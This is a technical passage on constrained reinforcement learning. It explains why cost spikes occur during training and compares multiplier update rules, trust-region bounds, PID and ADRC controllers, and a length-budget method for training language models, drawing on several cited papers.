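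At a limit of 25, the fixed values produced final costs from 0.5 to 28 across the eight tasks, while the standard learned multiplier produced costs from 20 to 28. Part of the fixed values' error arose because Spoor and colleagues chose them from smoothed curves averaged over seeds. Even so, the comparison is a good argument for feedback, because a learned multiplier, unlike a fixed one, can correct for a seed or task that behaves unexpectedly. The figures cover only the last 5% of training, so they don't show how large the earlier spikes were. Neither learned rule was consistently better, and their ranking changed with the cost limit.

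### One multiplier for every state

A limit on the cost return needs only one multiplier. Some designers instead want a separate limit in every state, so that safe behaviour in one state can't make up for danger in another. Each state then needs its own multiplier. Since a robot can encounter infinitely many states, the usual solution is a multiplier network, a neural network that outputs a value of λ for each state it is given.

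*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains why using a network to set the multipliers makes oscillation worse. Each state's multiplier still lags as usual, and the network also spreads errors from one state to another. Raising the penalty at a hazard tends to raise it in safe states nearby, because a neural network gives similar outputs for similar inputs. The agent may then avoid the whole area and stop collecting data there. As the network trains on data from elsewhere, it can lose the penalty at the hazard, and the agent then has no reason to stay away. A gradient step on the network's weights also does not change each state's λ by the amount the standard update prescribes.

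In their experiments on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds each, both a single multiplier and a multiplier network oscillated markedly. That comparison alone doesn't show how much the network adds. A test of their own method, which combines an extra penalty with a different way of training the network, gives better evidence. When they kept the penalty but went back to ordinary gradient steps for the network, the oscillations grew, so the way the network learns does contribute. Slowing the network down brings back the familiar trade-off, because it leaves time for violations in every state whose penalty is still too low. Yet the convergence proof for multiplier networks also requires them to learn more slowly than the policy, according to the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

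## Why can a single policy update raise cost sharply?

A lagging multiplier lets cost build up over many updates. Cost can also jump in a single update, even when the penalty is about right. The algorithm chooses the update using data from the old policy, but the new policy's cost depends on the states that the new policy visits.

### Two changes that multiply

Suppose a robot passes one junction per episode. It turns left into a narrow passage with probability 0.1, and once in the passage it drives fast with probability 0.1. Driving fast there leads to 100 unsafe steps, and nothing else in the episode has a cost. The cost return is 0.1 × 0.1 × 100 = 1. If an update raises both probabilities to 0.3, the cost return rises to 0.3 × 0.3 × 100 = 9.

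The surrogate predicts a cost of only 5. It evaluates the extra left turns as if the robot still drove fast in the passage 10% of the time, which adds 2, and the faster driving as if the robot still entered the passage in 10% of episodes, which adds another 2. It leaves out the product of the two changes, 0.2 × 0.2 × 100 = 4. With a cost limit of 5, an algorithm that relies on the surrogate would accept this update.

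A trust region may not prevent the rise in cost either, because it limits the average KL divergence over all the states that the old policy visited. The divergence at each of the two decisions is about 0.15, but if the episode has 1,000 steps and the robot's other actions stay the same, the average is below 0.0002, far inside a trust region of δ = 0.01.

### A bound on the error

Achiam and colleagues proved a limit on how large this error can be. Call the old policy π and the new one π′. The cost advantage A_C(s, a) is the advantage under π with cost in place of reward. The proof begins with an exact identity:

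J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[A_C(s, a)], with s drawn from ρ′ and a from π′.

Here ρ′ is the distribution of states that the new policy visits, with less weight on later steps. The identity follows from writing the advantage as the expected value of C + γV_C(s_next) − V_C(s), where V_C is the expected future cost under the old policy. Summing these terms, with discounting, over an episode of the new policy cancels every V_C except the one at the starting state, which leaves the new policy's cost minus the old policy's.

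Nobody can sample from ρ′ before making the update. The surrogate therefore uses ρ, the distribution of states that the old policy visited:

L(π′) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[A_C(s, a)], with s drawn from ρ and a from π′.

This substitution causes an error of at most ‖ρ′ − ρ‖₁ · ε_C/(1 − γ). The first factor is the sum, over all states, of the absolute differences between the two distributions. ε_C is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the cost advantage averaged over the new policy's actions.

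It remains to relate the change in states to the change in actions. The total variation TV(s) is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities in state s. Achiam and colleagues showed that

‖ρ′ − ρ‖₁ ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ) · E[TV(s)], with s drawn from ρ.

The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears because one different action can change every later state. By Pinsker's inequality, TV is at most √(KL/2), so an average KL divergence of δ or less keeps the average TV at or below √(δ/2). If the update also satisfies the surrogate constraint, J_C(π) + L(π′) ≤ d, then

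J_C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C/(1 − γ)².

The last term is the worst-case violation after one CPO update.

### The bound in numbers

With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, √(2δ) is 0.141 and 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000, so the bound allows an excess of about 1,400·ε_C, or 140 if ε_C is 0.1. If cost per step is at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so the bound doesn't rule out any policy. Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 in their experiments, which allows an excess of about 5,600·ε_C, while the highest possible discounted cost under the same per-step limit is 200.

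Bounds for later algorithms have the same form. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cen and colleagues, 2022) introduced CVPO, which first computes better action probabilities and then fits the policy to them. Its bound is 1,500·ε_C at the same settings. Milosevic and colleagues state a version with 1 − γ in place of (1 − γ)², but they also multiply all costs by 1 − γ, so the guarantee is no stronger.

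The bound greatly overestimates how far cost rises in practice. With cost limits of 10 or less, CPO kept cost close to the limit in Achiam and colleagues' tasks, even without an added safety margin. Much of the overestimate comes from the step that bounds the change in the state distribution by the change in actions. At δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this step allows ‖ρ′ − ρ‖₁ to be as large as 14, although the L1 distance between two probability distributions cannot exceed 2. Capping the distance at 2 reduces the possible excess to 200·ε_C, or 20 when ε_C is 0.1. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar cap in a bound for training language models, where it removes the quadratic dependence on the length of the text.

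Even an excess of 20 would be a severe violation, since 25 evenly spread unsafe steps have a discounted cost of only about 2.5. The value of 0.1 for ε_C may also be too low, because ε_C is a maximum over all states and a single dangerous state can determine it. In the junction example ε_C is 20, because the new policy is 0.2 more likely to drive fast in the passage and doing so has a cost of 100.

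An algorithm could make its steps small enough for the original bound to guarantee a low excess cost. Guaranteeing an excess of at most 2.5 with ε_C = 0.1 would require a δ about 3,000 times smaller than 0.01. As with TRPO, steps that small would be impractical, so CPO uses an ordinary trust region, which gives a weaker guarantee.

### Step size and horizon

The formula still helps identify risky updates. The possible excess grows with √δ, so it halves when δ is divided by four. The actual error often shrinks faster, because ε_C also falls as the new policy gets closer to the old one. In the junction example, raising both probabilities to 0.2 instead of 0.3 halves the change and cuts the surrogate's error from 4 to 1.

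Two small updates are therefore safer than one large one, provided that the algorithm collects new data in between. After the first update, the robot's true cost return would be 4, not the 3 that the surrogate predicted. The algorithm would detect from the new episodes that it had little room left under the limit of 5. This approach requires an extra batch of episodes.

The horizon matters even more. *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) points out that the error in bounds of this kind scales with the square of the effective horizon, which is 1/(1 − γ) with discounting and the episode length without it. Moving from γ = 0.99 to an undiscounted episode of 1,000 steps therefore multiplies the possible excess by roughly 100, but the highest possible cost by only 10. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*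 (2025) reports that, for texts of 4,096 tokens, a classical bound allows an error of about 1,677 even with δ = 0.0001, and calls this vacuous.

Long horizons cause problems in practice as well as in theory, because small changes to the policy compound. Suppose a legged robot must choose the right movement 50 times in a row to reach running speed, after which it breaks a speed limit for 500 steps at a cost of 1 per step. If it gets a movement wrong, it falls and incurs no cost. When it chooses each movement correctly with 90% probability, its expected cost return is 2.6. An update that raises the probability to 95% increases the expected cost return to 38, but the surrogate predicts only 9.7. With a cost limit of 25, the update would violate the constraint even though the surrogate predicts that it is satisfied.

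Something similar may have contributed to the overshoot of the simulated ant that suddenly learned to run, although its multiplier also adjusted too slowly. An agent about to learn a new skill is at risk because a modest change in its action probabilities can greatly change where it ends up.

### Too few episodes

The bound assumes exact values for the cost return and the advantages, but the algorithm estimates both from a batch of episodes. If the true cost return is 25 and the batch averages 18, an algorithm with a limit of 25 will allow an increase of up to 7, even though the policy is already at the limit. Errors of this size were typical in the earlier example of a policy with occasional high-cost episodes.

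*Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* (Sikchi, Zhou and Held, 2021) tested the effect of sample size in a problem simple enough to isolate it. An agent starts at the centre of a plane and takes 10 steps, each of up to 0.2 along each axis plus a little random noise. Reward and cost both equal the distance from the centre, so any gain in reward raises the cost by the same amount. The cost limit is 2, but an agent that headed straight for a corner would collect more than 12, so the incentive to break the limit is strong.

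"Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization" compares CPO, SDDPG and the paper's own method, LBPO. Each was trained for 100 epochs with five seeds, using different numbers of samples to estimate future cost. SDDPG restricts how much extra cost the new policy's action may add in each state. LBPO adds a barrier, a penalty that grows without bound as the cost approaches what the update allows. With fewer samples, violations rose quickly under CPO and SDDPG, while LBPO was less sensitive.

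Only the sample size varied, so this is good evidence that estimation error alone causes violations. The result doesn't show that LBPO estimates cost more accurately. Its barrier keeps the policy further from the limit, so the same error is less likely to cause a violation.

### Errors in the cost critic

More episodes reduce random error, but a cost critic can also be biased. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* that cost critics tend to underestimate cost and that this is a key cause of violations during training.

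An algorithm that chooses the action with the lowest estimated cost favours actions whose cost the critic has underestimated. Suppose two actions both lead to a cost of 10, and the critic's estimate for each is independently and equally likely to be 8 or 12. The lower of the two estimates is 8 three times out of four, so on average it is 9. Critics usually learn partly from their own predictions for the next state, which spreads the error to earlier states.

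Gao and colleagues checked for this bias by running 1,000 episodes with the current policy at various points in training and comparing the average discounted cost with the critic's estimate. They tested CPO and the PID method of Stooke and colleagues, and found that the critic's estimates were consistently too low in several environments.

The search for the lowest-cost action may not fully explain this result. That search biases a critic that learns the cost of the best available action, whereas CPO's critic learns the cost of the actions the policy actually takes. An outdated critic is another possible cause. While cost is rising, a critic trained on earlier batches will tend to lag behind, and it will underestimate cost most as a spike begins.

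Gao and colleagues' remedy, MICE, stores states in which the agent recently incurred a cost and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them. They tested it on eight simulated tasks, with six seeds each and a cost limit of 25. MICE had fewer violations than the methods they compared it with, and its average cost stayed below 25 throughout training in the four tasks with a speed limit. Its critic's estimates were also closer to the true cost.

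An extra cost near hazards would make any agent more careful, so a drop in violations doesn't prove that underestimation had been causing them. A further test by Gao and colleagues, which replaced the extra cost with a fixed constant, helps separate the two explanations. Reward fell, and a constant of 5 led to more frequent violations than a constant of 3. Simply raising the estimates is therefore not enough. A constant raises them equally everywhere, which doesn't help the agent tell a dangerous action from a safe one.

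Random errors in the critic also do harm. In Milosevic and colleagues' ant experiment, critic noise raised cost regret but lowered the final reward only slightly, so an engineer who looked only at reward could easily miss the problem. Milosevic and colleagues also attribute part of CPO's overshoot to noisy estimates of the cost advantage.

Relying less on the critic can also lead to unsafe updates. Achiam and colleagues could adjust how much their advantage estimates relied on observed costs rather than the critic's predictions. For the more complex robots, relying entirely on observed costs made the estimated cost gradient much too large, and CPO took unsafe steps. One likely reason is that noise tends to make an estimated gradient larger. If the estimated gradient is twice its true size, an update calculated to lower cost by 10 lowers it by only about 5.

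Reusing old episodes provides more data, but the data come from policies that behaved differently from the current one. Liu and colleagues tested three algorithms that learn from stored episodes, each with a PID-controlled multiplier. After convergence, these algorithms kept to the cost limit less well than methods that used only fresh data. CVPO also learns from stored episodes but did better than most of the alternatives, so old data need not lead to violations.

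### Linearisation

Finding the best policy that satisfies the surrogate constraint takes too much computation for a large network, so the practical version of CPO makes further approximations. It replaces the surrogate cost with a linear function of the network's weights and the KL divergence with a quadratic one. Both approximations are accurate for very small steps.

In the junction example, this error combines with the earlier one. Suppose a separate weight controls each of the two probabilities through a logistic curve, which is shallow near 0 and steeper towards 0.5. The tangent at 0.1 predicts that the update will raise each probability to 0.22, but it actually raises each to 0.3. The linear estimate of the new cost return is then 3.4, compared with 5 for the surrogate and a true value of 9.

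As a partial safeguard, CPO evaluates the surrogate without the straight-line approximation after computing a step, then shortens the step until the surrogate meets the limit. This check can detect the gap between 3.4 and 5 but not the gap between 5 and 9, because the surrogate still relies on the states that the old policy visited.

These errors seem to matter more in some tasks than in others. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, CPO failed to meet the cost limit in tasks where a robot had to reach goals or press buttons among obstacles. They thought the probable cause was approximation error in the update, but did not test its effect separately from those of sampling and critic error.

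### Clipping does not strictly limit the step

PPO's clipping removes the incentive to push an action's probability ratio beyond a chosen range, typically 0.8 to 1.2, but it does not keep the ratio within that range. PPO takes many small gradient steps on the same batch, and because all actions share the network's weights, a step that adjusts one action's probability can push another action's ratio well outside the range.

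*Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) shows that PPO's clipping bounds neither the ratio of new to old action probabilities nor the KL divergence between the two policies. Even bounding the ratio for the sampled action would not bound the divergence, because the probabilities of other actions can change a great deal while that ratio stays close to 1. A robot with continuous controls, for example, tries only one of infinitely many actions each time it visits a state.

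*You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) adds that if the ratios stayed within bounds for every action, the total variation (TV) would be bounded too. Both papers concern reward, but the same reasoning applies to cost. Ratios between 0.8 and 1.2 for all actions would keep TV at or below 0.1 in every state. With γ = 0.99, Achiam and colleagues' bound would then allow a surrogate error of about 2,000·ε_C, which is larger than the 1,400·ε_C for a trust region of 0.01. Even strict clipping would therefore leave room for a large jump in cost, and PPO's clipping does not guarantee that the ratios stay within bounds.

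## Can a better rule for the multiplier damp the spikes?

The standard multiplier reacts late because it depends only on accumulated violations. Stooke and colleagues proposed a rule that also responds to the size of the current violation and to how fast cost is rising. This combination is called PID (proportional, integral and derivative) control and is widely used in engineering.

### The PID update

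After each batch, the rule computes the multiplier in four steps:

Δ = J_C − d

∂ = max(0, J_C − previous J_C)

I ← max(0, I + Δ)

λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂)

The designer chooses three gains, K_P, K_I and K_D. The standard rule uses only the running total I, and its learning rate α corresponds to K_I. The proportional term K_P·Δ raises the penalty as soon as cost passes the limit and lowers it as soon as cost drops back. The derivative term K_D·∂ responds to any rise in cost, even below the limit, so it can act before a violation. It ignores falls in cost, so it doesn't hinder recovery.

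In the earlier example of five batches with costs of 35, 45, 40, 30 and 20, the integral term alone gave a penalty that peaked two batches after cost did. Adding a proportional term with K_P = 0.05 changes the five penalties to 0.60, 1.30, 1.20, 0.75 and 0.20. The penalty now peaks in the same batch as cost and is mostly gone by the fifth.

The integral term is still necessary. When cost stays at the limit, the other two terms are zero, so only the integral term can provide the penalty that keeps cost there.

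### How the proportional term adds friction

In Platt and Barr's analysis, λ changes at the rate αg, where g = J_C − d. A proportional term makes λ depend on g directly, which adds the rate of change of g:

λ′ = αg + K_P·g′, where g′ = ∇gᵀθ′.

Substituting this into the equation for the policy's parameters gives

θ″ + (A + K_P·∇g∇gᵀ)θ′ + αg∇g = 0.

The spring force is the same as before, but the damping matrix gains the term K_P∇g∇gᵀ. Because θ′ᵀ∇g∇gᵀθ′ = (g′)², this term drains energy at a rate of K_P(g′)², which is never negative and is highest when cost is changing fastest. The term adds no friction to movements that leave cost unchanged, so it can't stabilise training that is unstable for some other reason.

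The derivative term instead multiplies the acceleration by I + K_D·∇g∇gᵀ (where I is now the identity matrix), which in effect adds inertia. Cost therefore approaches the limit more slowly. But the added inertia also weakens the effect of any existing friction, and Stooke and colleagues warn that derivative control may be prone to instability.

### The toy model with each term

In the undamped toy model, reward pushes cost up by 1 per update and the penalty pushes it down by λ. With α = 0.01, the terms have these effects:

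| Gains | First peak above the limit | Afterwards | Cost regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| K_P = 0, K_D = 0 | 10 | Swings of 10 continue | 200 per cycle of 63 updates |
| K_P = 0.2 | 3.7 | Cost settles at the limit | 100 in total |
| K_D = 3 | 5 | Swings of 5 continue | 150 per cycle of 94 updates |
| K_P = 0.2, K_D = 3 | 2.7 | Cost settles at the limit | 100 in total |

In this model, the smallest proportional gain that ends the oscillation is 2√α, which is 0.2 here, so a faster integral needs a larger proportional gain. With a gain of 0.2, cost exceeds the limit by t·e^(−0.1t) when t updates have passed since it reached the limit. This excess peaks at 10/e, or about 3.7.

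The derivative gain alone halves the overshoot because cost rises at only 0.25 per update instead of 1. λ is already 0.75 when cost reaches the limit. The swings continue because there is still no damping.

Both runs that settle have a cost regret of 100, the minimum possible when the running total has to raise λ from 0 to 1 at α = 0.01. The other two terms change how high the violations are and prevent them from recurring, but they don't reduce this minimum. Raising the proportional gain to K_P = 1 lowers the peak to about 1, but cost then takes hundreds of updates to return to the limit.

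Noise in the batch averages adds to the difficulty. In the earlier example of a policy with occasional high-cost episodes, the batch average was typically off by 7. When K_P is 0.2, an error of that size moves λ by 1.4, which is more than the whole penalty needed in the toy model. Stooke and colleagues therefore smoothed the signal, giving each new batch a weight of 5% in the proportional term and 10% in the derivative term.

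Smoothing with a weight of 5% delays the signal by about 19 updates on average. In the toy model, that is enough to bring the oscillation back, although each peak is now little more than half as high as the last. For the derivative term, however, smoothing is essential. If λ responded only to the latest change, with K_D = 3, a cost rise of 1 would produce a penalty of 3, and cost would fall by 2 at the next update. The penalty would then disappear and cost would rise again. With a weight of 10%, cost rises steadily by 0.25 per update.

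### The Safety Gym experiments

Stooke and colleagues extended their tests of the multiplier's learning rate, now called K_I, by setting K_P to 0.25 and 1 as well as 0, again with four runs at each setting. In the four Safety Gym tasks, the simple robot reached goals (cost limit 25), the car pressed buttons (50), and the four-legged robot either pressed buttons (200) or reached goals among dense hazards (50).

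In all four tasks, both non-zero values of K_P reduced cost regret as long as K_I was below 0.1. At higher K_I, the integral term acted so fast that the proportional term made little difference. In the dense-hazard task, proportional control reduced most oscillations to the level of the noise for K_I above 0.0001, and reward stayed fairly high for K_I below 0.1, so K_I worked acceptably over a range of about a thousandfold. The plain multiplier could not achieve some combinations of high reward and low regret at any learning rate.

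The steadier penalty probably explains the better reward. With K_I = 0.001 and proportional control, the weight on cost stayed fairly constant, so the agent could learn from reward at every update. The fast plain multiplier had prevented this.

There is less evidence for the derivative term. It removed the overshoot in the button task for the four-legged robot, with and without proportional control. In two simpler tasks, the researchers raised the cost limit partway through training, from 10 to 35 and from 50 to 100, and the derivative term made cost climb more gradually towards the new limit. On a real system, a slower climb gives a person watching the training more time to step in.

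### Keeping the penalty in a workable range

A rule that can raise λ quickly can also produce very large policy updates. At λ = 9, the cost gradient has nine times the weight of the reward gradient, so the combined step can be up to ten times as long as it would be with equal weights summing to 1. Stooke and colleagues prevented this by dividing the objective by 1 + λ, which for plain gradient steps is the same as dividing the policy's learning rate by 1 + λ. They also rescaled the objective for the plain multiplier, so the rescaling can't explain the advantage of PID control in their comparison.

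With rescaling, raising λ has less effect the higher λ already is. Raising it from 0 to 1 moves half the total weight from reward to cost, whereas raising it from 9 to 10 moves less than one percentage point. A controller whose λ is already high can therefore shift little more weight to cost.

To make the right value of λ independent of the units of reward, Stooke and colleagues multiplied the cost gradient by

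β = ‖∇J‖ / ‖∇J_C‖,

the ratio of the two gradients' lengths. At λ = 1, reward and cost then pull equally hard whatever their units. In the simple goal task, with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10, the three learning curves were very different without balancing and nearly identical with it. This is strong evidence that balancing solves the problem of units, but it doesn't give every task the same best λ, as the fixed multipliers of Spoor and colleagues showed. A possible weakness is that a very safe policy has a small cost gradient consisting mostly of noise, which β would magnify.

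The PID rule stops the running total from falling below zero. Without that floor, an agent whose cost was below the limit early in training would build up a negative total, which would delay the penalty later. In the toy model, cost takes 25 updates to climb from 0 to the limit, and by then K_I·I would be −3.1. The penalty would not begin until cost was 25 above the limit, and the overshoot would be 27 instead of 10.

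Control engineers call this problem windup, and it can happen in the other direction too. If λ climbs to 100 during a long violation and cost then drops to 10 below the limit, the plain rule with α = 0.01 needs 990 updates to bring λ back to 1. During those updates the agent learns almost nothing about reward. A ceiling on λ shortens this delay. The usual ceiling of 100, which both Zhang and colleagues and Spoor and colleagues used for their PID runs, gives little protection, because with rescaling cost already has 99% of the weight at that value. A much lower ceiling can make the violation permanent if holding cost at the limit takes a larger penalty than the ceiling allows.

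### ADRC-Lagrangian

Zhang and colleagues argue that PID control remains fragile because its gains are fixed while the agent, and therefore the system being controlled, keeps changing. They used another technique from control engineering, active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which adds a target that changes over time and an estimate of the disturbances affecting cost.

The target r starts at the current cost, with its current slope, and moves smoothly to the limit:

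r″ = −2c·r′ − c²(r − d).

The equation is critically damped, meaning that the target approaches d as fast as it can without oscillating, at a speed set by the constant c. Suppose cost starts at 75 with no slope, the limit is 25, and c is 0.1 per update. The target is about 62 after 10 updates, 45 after 20, 35 after 30 and 27 after 50. The controller penalises only cost above this target, so it doesn't build up a large penalty while cost is still far above the limit. When cost starts below the limit, the target starts low too, so the effective limit is stricter at first.

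The second component, the observer, relies on a simple model in which the penalty slows the growth of cost:

x″ = f − λ,

where x is the cost return and f, the disturbance, stands for everything else, such as a newly learned skill or noise. The observer compares how cost actually accelerated with what λ should have caused and attributes the difference to f. The controller then sets

λ = k₁(x − r) + k₂(x′ − r′) + f̂ − r″,

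where f̂ is the estimate of f. If the estimate were perfect, the disturbance would cancel out and the gap between cost and target would shrink like a damped spring, with stiffness k₁ and friction k₂. In practice the estimate lags, and a gain ω determines how quickly it catches up.

This looks very different from PID control, but writing out f̂ gives

λ = (k₁ + ωk₂)(x − r) + (k₂ + ω)(x′ − r′) + ωk₁∫(x − r)dt − r″.

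These are proportional, derivative and integral terms around a moving target. Besides the target, the new element is how the algorithm chooses the gains. It uses recent costs to estimate how sensitive the disturbance is to the cost and the cost's rate of change, and calculates a value that ω must exceed for the model to be stable.

Zhang and colleagues proved that, in this model, the gap between cost and target eventually stays within a bound proportional to the disturbance's rate of change divided by ω. They present the model as a local abstraction, so the proof doesn't guarantee anything about the cost of a neural network policy. Raising ω tightens the bound but also raises the derivative gain, which amplifies noise.

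### Where ADRC helped and where it didn't

The main experiments covered 12 tasks, from three robots (a car, a racing car and a four-legged ant) and four jobs. Zhang and colleagues combined each multiplier rule with PPO, TRPO and two algorithms that learn from stored episodes, DDPG and TD3. They used five seeds and a cost limit of 25. These are some of the shares of training episodes that exceeded the limit:

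| Algorithm and task | Plain | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, car pushing a box | 54.9% | 44.8% | 29.1% |
| TRPO, ant moving in a circle | 20.8% | 17.7% | 0.1% |
| PPO, car pressing buttons | 89.8% | 85.1% | 50.2% |
| PPO, racing car pushing a box | 57.9% | 70.8% | 47.3% |
| TD3, racing car reaching goals | 75.3% | 73.3% | 71.2% |
| TD3, racing car pressing buttons | 72.5% | 86.0% | 84.5% |

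The paper's main results list the first row's figures under the box-pushing task, but its appendix lists them under the goal task and gives 48.2%, 40.1% and 34.8% for pushing. ADRC has the lowest rate either way, but its advantage over PID is much smaller in the appendix's pushing figures.

ADRC gave large improvements with PPO and TRPO in most tasks where violations were common. Its weakest results were with DDPG and TD3 on the racing car, and the plain multiplier did best in the last row. The extra lag from stored episodes may be why better control helped less there, but the experiments don't test this.

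The improvement comes partly from agents being more cautious, as well as steadier. In the ant's circle task with TRPO, average training cost fell from 16.1 under PID to 5.7 under ADRC, far below the limit of 25. Such caution can reduce reward. In simulated hopping under a speed limit with TRPO, ADRC reduced the violation rate from 39.3% to 0.9%, but average reward during training fell by a quarter, from 1,448 to 1,081. The loss need not be permanent, because in a separate test of finished hopping policies the reward was 1,384 with ADRC and 1,038 with PID. In a swimming task with TRPO, ADRC led to fewer violations and more reward during training.

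Zhang and colleagues tested the two components by removing each in turn. One variant kept the self-adjusting gains but used the limit itself as its target, and the other kept the moving target but used the PID baseline's gains. When PPO trained the racing car to reach goals, the violation rate was 33.1% for full ADRC and 79.3% for PID. The two variants had rates of 65.4% and 54.1%, so both components seem to matter. It isn't clear which matters more, because the variants' labels are swapped between two tables in the paper.

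The differences may also be partly due to chance. On the same task, full ADRC averaged 47.1% over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 21.6 points, about twice the 11-point gap between the variants. In the car's button task with PPO, full ADRC scored 93.7%, and removing the moving target barely changed the score (92.5%).

### Limits that start loose

The moving target allows violations early in training by design. In the example that starts at a cost of 75, an agent that followed the target exactly would accumulate a cost regret of about 1,000 before reaching the limit. The toy model with K_P = 0.2 and a fixed limit would bring cost down from 75 within 13 updates, with a regret of about 215 and a brief dip below the limit. This comparison favors the fixed limit, because the toy model has no noise and doesn't restrict how fast the penalty can reduce cost. Still, a gradual approach is worthwhile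 only if abrupt enforcement would have caused more violations later.

Zhang and colleagues counted violations against the final limit, so their results include those the moving target allowed. With TRPO, in the task where the racing car reaches goals, all five values of c they tried, from 0.05 to 0.25, gave lower violation rates than PID. In the car's pushing task, the slowest target gave a higher rate than PID (46.3% against 38.4%), as one would expect if it allowed violations for too long. But with PPO in the same task, the rate went from 44.7% at 0.05 to 16.3%, 56.7%, 12.3% and 34.0% as c increased. A plausible effect of c would not rise and fall like this, so the variation is probably noise between runs.

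Another reason to start with a loose limit is that the final limit can make learning nearly impossible. *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2025) studies agents that earn a reward only if they finish the task and keep the whole episode's cost within a budget. One of its test problems is a tree of 12 left-or-right choices with 4,096 possible endings, only one of which meets the final budget. A random policy finds that ending once in 4,096 attempts on average and learns nothing from the rest.

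Their method has no multiplier. It uses recent episodes to pick the budget closest to the final one that still lets the agent succeed about half the time, so the budget tightens as the agent improves. They proved that, for a tree of depth H, the number of episodes needed grows like H³ with a version of this schedule and like 2^H when the final budget is imposed from the start. In their experiments, the adaptive schedule also beat training on the final budget. A schedule that tightened at a fixed exponential rate worked well when every task had the same final budget but was inconsistent when budgets differed.

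These results support using loose limits to help an agent learn a hard task, but not to reduce violations. In one of the environments, a loose budget lets the agent walk through lava while it learns the route. The approach makes sense in a simulator, but on a physical robot, a violation the schedule permits is as harmful as one caused by a lagging multiplier.

### Do PID gains transfer between tasks?

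Zhang and colleagues claim that PID gains suited to one task rarely work well in others. Stooke and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite, that PID control makes the choice of settings less critical.

The direct test behind the first claim is weak. It varied only the derivative gain, in two car tasks with PPO. In the button task, the violation rate was above 99% at every gain, so the test could not have detected much. In the pushing task, the rate was 50.6%, 66.0% and 67.3% for gains of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, then rose to 99.8% at 0.001. Reducing the gain from 0.01 to 0.001 is very unlikely to have caused that rise. If cost rises by 10, a gain of 0.01 adds only 0.1 to λ and a gain of 0.001 adds 0.01, so both settings are close to having no derivative term.

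Better support comes from the main experiments, which used one set of PID gains for all 12 tasks. PID had a higher violation rate than the plain multiplier in several cases, including two in the table above, so fixed gains evidently don't transfer to every task. This is compatible with the narrower robustness result from Stooke and colleagues, who found that in four tasks, with gains they had chosen by hand, adding a proportional term helped across a wide range of integral gains.

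ADRC adjusts its gain ω automatically, but the designer still has to choose k₁, k₂ and c. In the car's pushing task with PPO, raising k₁ from 0.1 to 1 increased the violation rate from 16.3% to 86.1%, higher than with PID (67.3%) or the plain multiplier (46.4%).

Spoor and colleagues found no consistent winner between the plain rule and PID, but this is weak evidence against PID because they tried only one PID setting, with K_P and K_I both at 0.0001 and no derivative term. At that gain, a violation of 100 adds only 0.01 to λ through the proportional term. The smaller of the proportional gains that Stooke and colleagues used was about 250 times as strong, even after adjusting for their scaling costs down by a factor of ten.

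Spoor and colleagues therefore tested something close to a plain multiplier with a very slow learning rate, and some of their results look like what such a multiplier would produce. In the simple robot's goal task with a limit of 10, the PID runs still averaged a cost of 27.5 at the end of training, while the plain rule averaged 9.1. These results show that a badly chosen PID setting can be worse than the plain rule, but they provide little evidence about whether well-chosen gains damp spikes earlier in training.

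### Multipliers in language-model training

The same feedback loop appears when developers use reinforcement learning to train language models. Models trained to solve mathematical problems tend to write very long answers, which are slow and expensive to produce. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, treat the length of an answer as its cost and set a limit of B tokens (words or pieces of words) on the average length. The model earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. After each batch, the multiplier changes by the rule

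λ ← λ + η(L̄/B − 1), kept between 0 and a ceiling Λ,

where L̄ is the batch's average length and η is the learning rate. This is the plain integral rule with a ceiling, so one would expect it to overshoot.

Liu and colleagues found that the standard linear cost, (L − B)/B, where L is the answer's length and B is the budget, can push cost too low. With a budget of 550 tokens, a model with 1.5 billion parameters began to write answers of fewer than 10 tokens, and its accuracy during training fell from 40% to 8%. The linear cost is negative for answers under the budget, so whenever the multiplier λ is above zero, the model is rewarded for shortening answers that already meet the budget.

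The training algorithm adds to this pressure. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and the algorithm scores each answer by how far its reward is above or below the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If all the answers are correct, or all are wrong, their rewards differ only because of the length penalty. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels λ, so even a tiny penalty pushes towards shorter answers as strongly as a large one.

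Liu and colleagues replaced the linear cost with max(0, (L − B)/B), which does not reward going below the budget, and the collapse disappeared. The multiplier λ still follows the true average, so it can fall again once answers are short enough.

The change can in principle reduce accuracy, because the limit applies to the average length but the new cost penalises every long answer, including those to hard questions that need the space. Liu and colleagues proved that the resulting loss of accuracy is at most B divided by the maximum answer length. With a budget of 2,000 and a maximum of about 4,000, this bound is about 50 percentage points, which offers little reassurance. Measured losses were far smaller. At that budget, the model DeepScaleR-1.5B averaged 50.3% on four mathematics tests, down from 51.1%, with 52% fewer tokens.

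The usual ceiling on λ is 100. Liu and colleagues chose theirs more carefully, deriving it from the requirement that a correct answer never score below a wrong one that stays within the budget. With a budget of 1,000 tokens and a maximum of 4,000, the longest correct answer has a cost of 3, so λ must not exceed 1/3.

With these two changes, the plain integral rule reached nearly the same final accuracy and length at learning rates of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.01. A learned multiplier also did better than a fixed one. At a budget of 1,000, it gave 47.1% accuracy with 1,643 tokens, while a fixed λ of 0.05 gave 41.5% with 1,528.

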